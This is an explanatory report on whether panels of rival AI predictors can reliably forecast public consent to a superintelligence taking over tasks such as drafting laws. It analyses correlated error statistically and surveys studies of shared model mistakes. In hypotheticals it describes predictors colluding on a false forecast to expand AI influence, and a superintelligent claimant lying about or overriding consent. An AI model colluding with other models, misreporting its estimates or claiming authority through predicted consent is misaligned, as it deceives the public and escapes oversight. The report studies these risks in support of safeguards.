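# Collusion and correlated error among rival AI systems predicting human consent

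## Why would rival AI systems be asked to predict consent?

Predicted consent is an estimate that people would agree to something if asked, not actual agreement. Doctors rely on it when a patient is unconscious, and pollsters produce something close to it before a referendum. It would matter much more if a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) claimed authority over people because they would accept it, and offered its own prediction as proof.

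An old legal principle holds that nobody should be judge in their own cause, and this superintelligence would be judging its own. It gains if the prediction comes out in its favour, so it might lie. It might also be honest and wrong, and people would then struggle to find the mistake because they could not follow its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that several ordinary safeguards fail when they don't. Rost also discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's less demanding theory, under which people need not understand an authority's reasons as long as they can judge its track record. But they have to judge the record for themselves, and if the gap in ability is large enough, they may not be able to do even that.

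Superior ability also doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Rost takes this point from the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy". Presumably, a superintelligence would bring up consent because its ability alone wouldn't give it that right.

The obvious remedy is to ask other AI systems. In this report, a predictor is an AI system that estimates what share of people would accept a stated proposal, and a panel is a set of rival predictors whose answers people compare or combine. People hope the rivals are clever enough to catch errors that people would miss, and that at least one has no reason to protect the claimant. Rost argues that safeguards that work separately when the gap in ability is modest begin to fail together when it is vast, because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. It is an open question whether a panel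 would avoid this problem. No experiment has tested predictors of consent to rule by a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

### A proposal to draft the laws

Suppose an AI system proposes to take over drafting a country's laws. The threshold for acceptance is 50% of the public. Five predictors each estimate support at about 60%.

The AI in the example wants the whole job of drafting, and AI systems already do small parts of it. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) describes congressional staff in the United States who draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. An adviser to the House office that checks the drafts told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing them than they would take to write bills from scratch. The United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025, and the prime minister said its AI system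 will regularly suggest updates to the country's legislation, according to the Dubai Media Office. Since then, a federal decree-law has barred AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, and people must review what the systems produce, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

### What the 60% might refer to

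If the country holds a vote and 60% say yes, those 60% have actually consented, but the other 40% may not have. Losers' consent is the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the result as fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested one way to strengthen it in a randomized experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy topics, and a display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. People who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, although every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. So whether outvoted people accept a decision depends partly on how it is presented to them, which a forecast of 60% support doesn't show.

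Before the vote, the 60% is a forecast. If support turns out to be 45%, everyone will see that the five predictors were wrong. But publishing the forecast may influence the vote. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports that the mere presence of an AI prediction can lead people to forgo a guaranteed reward, apparently because they align their choices with what the system predicts. Voting on a constitution is very different from giving up a reward in an experiment, but if the effect carries over, five AI systems announcing 60% could help create some of the support they forecast.

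The situation is much worse if the government cancels the vote after seeing the forecast. Researchers have already built forecasts that could stand in for votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports fine-tuning six off-the-shelf language models to predict political preferences that Brazilians had expressed during the 2022 presidential election. The larger idea is that each citizen could control a personal AI agent that might vote on their behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimate how people who abstained would have voted, across 363 scenarios of local budgeting and national elections. It concludes that participation remains irreplaceable. Both projects start from data on real voters and their choices, but in the example nobody has ever voted on such a proposal. If nobody ever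 does, there will be no way to tell whether the 60% forecast is right without another check, such as asking a random sample of citizens.

Finally, the 60% might be an estimate of what people would accept if they were better informed, rather than what anyone thinks now. The best-known version of this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, a goal for a superintelligence proposed by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with an imaginary man, Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition, as opposed to his decision. Under the full proposal, the AI does the same for all of humanity. It works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up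 further together, and it acts where those wishes agree.

It is easy to see how a claimant could abuse this. If 70% of voters rejected the proposal to draft the laws, the AI could reply that they would have accepted it had they understood it properly, and no vote could refute the reply. Yudkowsky saw the danger among humans: if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. (He thought that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and his proposal does allow a well-founded extrapolation to overrule a present decision.)

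Even on its own terms, coherent extrapolated volition would give the AI in the example little help. Yudkowsky allows that a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, so a correct forecast of lukewarm majority support would not establish much. Where people's future choices are hard to predict, he wants the system to leave options open and wait for them to decide. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account from an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the idea for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with complicated goals, and calls it far too hard for a first attempt. It also considers appointing one person to look at the result and say only "proceed" or "stop", which could catch a disaster but would also tempt people to override an answer merely because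 they dislike it.

### Does predicted consent bind anyone?

Suppose the five predictors are right, and 60% of people would say yes if asked today. An argument by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin implies that this gives the AI no authority. John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

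His example is a poker game in which the players find, halfway through a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, and another, who is about to win, refuses. Perhaps the second player would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand played with a short deck. But the reason to follow that rule is that it is fair, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that reason. Similarly, if AI-drafted laws would be better, that is an argument for the AI's proposal, and the AI can make it directly.

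Dworkin also gives the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, people who would accept AI-drafted laws this spring might learn something by autumn that changes their minds, and it would be unfair to hold them to a forecast made in spring.

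Dworkin did allow an exception for cases such as a doctor finding a man unconscious and bleeding. The doctor may ask whether the man would consent to a transfusion, and a confident yes helps to justify giving it. Medical researchers have since tried to make such guesses more systematic. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. This statistical model, built from large surveys, would infer an incapacitated patient's likely choice from characteristics such as age, religion and education. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out a standard objection, that decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values rather than correlations across a population. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a different design, a language model trained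 further on data from the individual patient.

All of these proposals are for people who cannot answer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* notes that for adults who can, the patient's own wishes are the guide. The voters in the example can answer, so someone could ask them instead of predicting their consent.

So Dworkin's objection seems right, but it leaves room for a more modest use of prediction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what a patient would have decided from the moral claim that doctors ought to act on the answer. A government can likewise treat a forecast of what voters would decide as evidence about whether to ask them now or wait, without treating it as binding. There is little point in holding a referendum this year if the predictors put support at 30%, but it may be worthwhile if they put it at 60%. An error then leads to a wasted vote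 or a delay, whereas if the forecast replaces the vote, the same error can put an AI system in charge of drafting the laws for a public that would have refused.

Asking people also comes closer to legitimacy as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes it, which is the audience's judgement that someone exercises power rightfully. The public has to make that judgement, even if an AI can forecast it. But a vote might not be enough. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) traces political legitimacy to informed consent and points out that people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand. They might not understand a superintelligence's proposal even after a referendum.

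### Why five matching answers may be worth little

Anyone who uses the forecast, even just to decide whether to hold a vote, needs to know how far to trust it. If five rivals agree on 60%, whether that is strong evidence depends on why they agree, which has a lot to do with how developers make language models.

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers each time to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model's behaviour using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers and tasks with checkable results. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online, on an international scientific review, notes that capability gains increasingly come from this later stage.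 This stage can also draw on a developer's written ideals. Anthropic describes the constitution it wrote for its Claude models as a crucial part of training that directly shapes their behaviour. Rival developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar methods, and some train on text that other models wrote.

The five predictors may therefore have learned the same mistake. Suppose their training text contains far more from people who enjoy writing about technology than from people who don't, and the first group likes the idea of AI-drafted laws more than the second does. If each predictor reports its best estimate as 60% when true support is 45%, they have made a shared error. Correlated error is the general tendency of predictors to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. When it is strong, five answers may tell people little more than one.

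Suppose instead that every predictor has correctly estimated support at 45%, and each expects AI systems like itself to gain influence if the proposal passes. They exchange messages, agree on 60% and all report that. This is collusion, in which predictors coordinate, to their joint benefit, on reports that differ from what they believe. They might do this without messages if each could foresee that the others would say 60%, which is called tacit coordination.

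The honest panel and the colluding panel both produce five reports near 60% when the true figure is 45%, but they call for different remedies. Better survey data would lead the honest predictors to revise their estimates, but it would do nothing about the colluders, which already had the right number. Cutting off communication might stop the colluders from agreeing on a figure, but it would not correct a mistake that came from the training data.

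Five answers can also match because training shaped all the predictors to please the same party. One company might have built the claimant and several panel members, or the people who rated the predictors' answers in post-training might have preferred optimistic answers about AI. Each predictor would then lean towards 60%. This is another source of correlated error if the training changed what the predictors believe about public opinion. If it changed only what they report, the reports are insincere, but the predictors haven't colluded, because each would have said 60% even if it were the only predictor.

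## How much does each extra predictor add when errors are correlated?

Suppose for now that the five predictors don't collude and honestly report their best estimates. The classic argument that five honest opinions beat one is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

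Suppose five predictors answer questions such as "Would most people accept AI-drafted laws?" If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, and all five are wrong about once in 3,000 questions. Even if each predictor is right only 60% of the time, the majority of a panel of 101 with independent errors is right about 98% of the time.

### Where the theorem needs independence

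The figure of once in 3,000 comes from raising 0.2 to the fifth power, which is valid only if one predictor's mistake doesn't change the chance that the others are mistaken. The claim that huge panels are nearly certain to be right needs the same assumption. If the answers behave like separate tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, the share of right answers in a huge panel settles close to the coin's bias, which is above half, so the majority is almost certainly right. But if all the predictors copy a single source, there is only one toss, and a panel of 5,000 is exactly as reliable as a single predictor.

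Keeping the predictors apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes assuming otherwise as a tempting mistake, because voters who never influence one another can still go wrong together when something else influences them all. Its examples are shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. Close equivalents for AI predictors are the same public text, similar post-training, and the same misleadingly worded question.

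Common causes of error, such as shared evidence, limit how accurate even a very large panel can be. Suppose the public evidence points to the right answer on nine questions out of ten, and each predictor has an independent 80% chance of being right on those nine. On the tenth question the evidence is misleading, and each predictor's chance falls to 20%. A single predictor is right 74% of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 85% of the time. Adding more predictors cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 90%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the tenth question. This is a simple case of a revised jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which is summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

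### Averaging percentages

The predictors in the example report percentages, and the obvious way to combine them is to average them. We assume that each predictor is as likely to be too high as too low, and that its typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is 6 percentage points, which makes the variance of its errors 36. We call the correlation between two predictors' errors r. It is 0 if one error gives no information about the other, and 1 if the errors rise and fall in exact proportion.

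The error of the average is the sum of the n individual errors, divided by n. To get its variance, square it. The squared sum contains n products of an error with itself, each of which equals the variance on average. It also contains n(n − 1) products of one predictor's error with another's, and each of these equals r times the variance on average. Adding them up and dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = variance of one predictor × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

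When r is 0, this is the familiar result that averaging n estimates divides the variance by n. When r is 1, averaging achieves nothing. In between, one can ask how many independent predictors would give an average with the same variance. This is the effective number of predictors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of predictors n grows, the effective number of independent predictors approaches but never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Even a small correlation therefore greatly reduces the benefit of a large panel. At r = 0.1, a hundred predictors are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no panel of any size is equivalent to more than ten.

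The idea of an effective sample size comes from survey research. The statistician Leslie Kish popularised it in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, partly to deal with interviews that come in clusters. Five people from one household tend to resemble each other, so they tell a pollster less than five people chosen at random. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out the corresponding result for people who consult several experts, and found that the limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine AI judges and estimated that they were worth about two independent judges.

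This is how large the typical error of the average would be, in percentage points:

| Number of predictors | Independent | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Five independent predictors would reduce the error from 6 points to 2.7. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, five predictors reduce it only to 5.5, as much as 1.2 independent predictors would, and adding more can't bring it below 5.4. For comparison, a poll of 100 randomly chosen citizens has a sampling error of about 5 points.

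The 0.8 is an assumption, but not an outlandish one. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu collect correlations for human experts. The figure is 0.60 for managers forecasting advertising sales at *Time* magazine and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting, with medicine and economic modelling in between or close to the top. However, their model concerns correlations between experts' estimates, and good experts' estimates move together partly because they all track the truth. Their errors could be much less correlated.

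The proposal to draft the laws depends on whether true support is above 50%. The five reports average 60%. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that every level of support seemed equally likely before the reports came in (a flat prior). If the predictors are independent, the chance that true support is below 50% is about 1 in 10,000. At r = 0.8, it is about 1 in 29. With a single predictor reporting 60%, it would be about 1 in 21, so the four extra predictors add very little when r = 0.8.

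The flat prior favors the claimant. Suppose votes on similar proposals gave people good reason to expect support of around 45%, give or take 10 points. Five independent reports would then leave about a 1 in 3,800 chance that support is below 50%. With correlated reports, the chance is about 1 in 11, because the panel's evidence is weaker and the prior expectation counts for more.

### Which predictor to add

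At r = 0.8, a sixth predictor just like the other five would cut the error of the average from 5.50 points to 5.48. Clemen and Winkler's formula implies that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) tried to give an intuition for this surprising result.

An independent predictor would help far more, even if it were much worse than the others. If its typical error were 10 points, giving it an equal one-sixth share of the average would still reduce the average's error to 4.9 points. Including it at that weight would do harm only if its typical error exceeded about 18 points. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result from Robin Hogarth in 1978, that adding experts who lower the average correlation within the group can be better than adding those with the best individual records.

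When predictions are averaged, it is often worth accepting less accurate predictors to gain diversity. Weak predictors do more harm in a majority vote, because every vote counts the same and a small group can decide the outcome. If a predictor that is right 90% of the time votes with two independent predictors that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

Which predictors share errors also matters. Suppose one company built three of the five, these three always make identical mistakes, and the other two are independent of them and of each other. The average correlation across all ten pairs is then 0.3, so the formula gives an effective number of 2.3. But in a majority vote the company's three predictors always win, so the panel is exactly as reliable as one of them. Someone who knew about the shared mistakes could raise the effective number to 3 by counting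 the company's predictors as one and averaging that one with the other two.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one of their tests, a panel of strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for three strong models, but the three strong models' majority vote was slightly more accurate.

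### When predictors only say yes or no

A government might ask two predictors to certify that most people would accept a proposal, rather than to estimate the exact percentage. It would go ahead only if both certified it. The dangerous case is false agreement, in which both certify a proposal that the public would reject.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of rejected proposals that each predictor wrongly certifies, and let r now be the correlation between those yes-or-no errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement as:

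false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is how often both would be wrong by coincidence if their errors were independent. The rest is the covariance of the errors, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. (The standard deviation of an error that happens with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).)

If each predictor wrongly certifies 20% of rejected proposals, two predictors with independent errors will both wrongly certify 4% of them. An error correlation of r = 0.4 adds 0.4 × 0.16, or 6.4 percentage points, which raises false agreement to 10.4%. The second predictor then catches only 48% of the first's false certifications, compared with 80% when their errors are independent.

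Two predictors cannot falsely agree more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If each wrongly certifies proposals at a rate of 20%, their rate of false agreement is at most 20%. It reaches that maximum when they are wrong on exactly the same proposals, so the second adds nothing. Making one predictor more accurate lowers the maximum, but making the pair more diverse may not reduce false agreement if the predictors also become less accurate.

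For example, the government might replace the second predictor with a less similar rival that lowers r from 0.4 to 0.2 but wrongly certifies 40% of rejected proposals. False agreement then rises from 10.4% to 11.9%, because the term for coincidental errors doubles from 4% to 8%, which outweighs the drop in the correlation term. This helps explain why Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely reduced false agreement.

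A second predictor can lower the rate of false agreement without being useful. A rival that always predicts rejection would bring the rate down to zero, but it would also block every proposal. Replacing the second predictor with a coin toss would bring the rate down to 10%, slightly better than the 10.4% from a real second predictor at r = 0.4, but would also block half of the proposals that people would have accepted. A more useful figure is the share of jointly certified proposals that the public would reject.

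The share of certified proposals that the public would reject depends on how many proposals are acceptable. Suppose half are, and each predictor wrongly rejects 20% of those and wrongly approves 20% of the rest. If the government relied on one predictor, the public would reject 20% of certified proposals. Requiring a second yes from an independent predictor would cut this to about 6%. If both types of mistake were correlated between the predictors at r = 0.4, it would be about 13%. A correlated rival is still worth consulting, but here it reduces the share by only about half as much as an independent one would.

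The formula for two predictors is not enough for five. If five predictors each wrongly certify 20% of rejected proposals and their errors are independent, all five will wrongly certify about 0.03%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the figure could be 8% or 1.5%, depending on why the errors are correlated. It is 8% if the predictors all follow the same source on four proposals in ten. It is 1.5% if about 38% of rejected proposals are tricky, each predictor independently has a 52% chance of certifying a tricky one, and no predictor certifies any of the others. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, so even a government that had measured every pair perfectly would not know how much to trust a unanimous yes.

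### Errors that leave no disagreement

Each predictor's error can be split into a part that all the predictors share and a part that is its own. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this split for panels of AI judges that score other models' answers. Averaging shrinks the individual parts because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. It doesn't shrink the shared part, which is the same in every report. The correlation r between predictors' errors is the shared part's fraction of each predictor's error variance.

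With a typical error of 6 points and r = 0.8, the part of the error that all predictors share is typically 5.4 points, so no panel's typical error can fall below that. The part individual to each predictor is typically 2.7 points, and averaging five predictors reduces it to 1.2.

Disagreement between the predictors reflects only their individual errors. The five reports might be 57%, 58%, 60%, 61% and 64%, a typical spread here. An analyst who had only these numbers and assumed independence would conclude that the average was accurate to within about 1.2 points, and that a true figure below 50% was practically impossible. The average's typical error is actually 5.5 points. If the analyst also knew from past questions that each predictor is usually off by about 6 points, they should suspect correlated errors, because independent predictors that inaccurate would give much more scattered reports.

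But a constant bias could escape even this check, because correlation measures whether errors vary together around their average, not the size of that average. Suppose every predictor overstates support for AI proposals by 15 points every time, with small independent errors on top. Then r is 0 and the effective number of five predictors is five, but their average will be very precise and 15 points too high. If true support is 45%, the average of a thousand such predictors would typically be even closer to 60% than the average of five. Comparing their reports with one another could not reveal the mistake, as Afrin and Shihab prove for errors common to a whole panel.

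## Do today's AI models make the same mistakes?

The correlation of 0.8 between the five predictors' errors was an assumption. Researchers have measured how often real models are wrong together, mostly by giving many models the same questions with known answers. None of those questions was about accepting rule by an AI.

### The same wrong answers

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

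Most of the researchers' data came from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

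Two models can easily share wrong answers more often than chance, however, because these figures for chance are calculated as if every wrong option were equally tempting. Multiple-choice questions often contain a trap, and two people who had never met would fall for the same one fairly often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Their measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is uninformative for yes-or-no questions, such as whether most people would accept a proposal, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

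Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took a different approach. They start from how often two models agree on all questions and correct for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is 0.57. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions don't count as completely different. But it still assumes that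 all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

With this measure, Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects AI judges. Nine models marked other models' written answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after a statistical adjustment for the marked models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A panel member asked to check forecasts might likewise overrate the forecast of a claimant that resembles it.

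Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers written by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after they adjusted for the gap in accuracy. This fits the earlier calculation in which a weaker but independent predictor improved the average. It doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the improvement. They point out that proving this would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it worse, which nobody has.

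### Nine judges and a hundred people

Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. This test comes closer to predicting consent because Kohli scored the judges against people's answers. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair of sentences, they had to say whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. However, the prompt asked the judges how the sentences were related, not how people would label them.

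On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges with the same accuracy. If the errors of the five predictors in the example were this correlated, the five would be equivalent to about two independent predictors.

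Panels of people did much better, with an effective number of 5.79 on the same items. Kohli estimated this by drawing ten labels per item from the mix of answers that the hundred people gave, so the estimate can't show whether particular people share habits. The comparison also favors people because the majority's answer counts as correct, even when most of them misread the sentence. That would be unfair in a test of logic, but a forecaster of public opinion has to reproduce such misreadings. On two other sets of items, the figures were 4.78 and 4.03 for people and 2.35 and 2.48 for AI models.

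Ambiguity alone doesn't seem to explain why the judges failed together. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Kohli also simulated independent judges that found the same items difficult. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel.

### Do models from rival companies make different mistakes?

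Two models are somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or an architecture (the design of the network). In a regression on the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points.

Kohli found that errors correlated only 0.047 more between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs matched judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. However, the panel contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, so it is weak evidence about families in general.

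In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a claim, rather than from written answers. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

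Even the drop in correlation may partly reflect model size. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only pairs of similar size, they could no longer detect the drop reliably, although few pairs were left. Their 15 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a government picks matters far more than whether their makers are rivals.

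### Do better models share more of their mistakes?

Accuracy seems to matter more than the developer, at least on Helm. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

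Better models may make similar mistakes partly because they fail mostly on hard questions, which other models also get wrong. But difficulty is probably not the main reason, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

Better models can share a larger part of their errors and still be safer. The earlier two predictors each wrongly certified 20% of rejected proposals and falsely agreed on 10.4%. If two better predictors each wrongly certify only 5%, but their errors have a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.4, they falsely agree on 3.6%. However, the second predictor then catches under 30% of the first one's mistakes, down from 48%, which makes it a less useful check.

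Both trends are based on models from early 2025 or before, but later studies have found strong correlations in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a subset of 15, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them (0.53 against 0.46 on the easier tests, and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder one). Because these studies use different questions and measures, they can't show whether correlation is still rising. None covers the strongest models released since the summer of 2026.

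### Forecasts of real events

Predicting consent seems closer to answering forecasting questions than to taking multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the models amount to a single oracle with noise.

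Spiro's measure doesn't support the claim that the models make the same mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.3. They have made opposite mistakes, but their errors are −0.3 and −0.7 if the event happens, and +0.7 and +0.3 if it doesn't. The two errors have the same sign either way, because each is a forecast minus the same outcome.

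Now suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5, and the two forecasters miss it by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of both errors, and each forecaster's own mistakes add 0.04:

correlation = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

Two forecasters with nothing in common would therefore score higher than any pair in Spiro's study. Two perfect forecasters would score 1. Spiro compares the models with members of human crowds, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. That comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same measure on similar questions.

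Some of the correlation is probably real. Human forecasters on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084 on these questions, and the models had between 0.16 and 0.18. If the human forecasts were the true probabilities, 0.084 of each model's error would be due to chance. Removing that part leaves an average correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors. Some of this may be shared ignorance, since the human forecasters could follow the news while the models had only the question, some background and what they had learned in training.

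Spiro's data also contain better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Luck should mostly cancel out over 568 questions, so the shared outcomes can't explain a bias of that size. A correlation doesn't reveal a constant bias like this one. The models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and the questions covered events of all kinds, but a shared bias towards "yes" is exactly the error that would favour a claimant.

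Questions with a numerical answer avoid the problem of the shared outcome. If true support for a proposal is 45%, a forecast of 60% is wrong by 15 points, and no random outcome adds to that error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, some tiny and some astronomically large. All the models' estimates were skewed towards about a million. After the researchers removed this common tendency, the correlations between different models' average errors on each question were still between 0.60 and 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once, but dropping the suspect questions changed little.

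*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found even more shared error among newer models. It had Claude Opus 4.7 and two recent Gemini models guess coefficients in statistical models, and the correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.96 to 0.99. Part of this seems to come from confusion between how strongly a variable is associated with an outcome overall and how much it matters when the other variables stay fixed. Correcting for this confusion lowered the correlations on real data where the variables overlap, but not on a randomized test. The sample was small, with 34 coefficients from four datasets.

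### When combining models helps

The most encouraging result comes from choosing the panel carefully. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs, like zipping two files together. Two answers that share a lot of structure compress better together than apart. The researchers then corrected for length and character frequency to measure how differently two models write.

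Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten. Differences in the meaning of their answers did not help predict shared mistakes. Five-model panels chosen for diverse writing gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no answer key, so a government could use it to choose predictors before any vote, but it has not been tested on forecasts of consent.

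In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) improved how models' forecasts are combined. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, forecast 94 yes-or-no questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorized the outcomes. Douven scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. The plain average of the models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A weighted combination, with weights learned from 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241.

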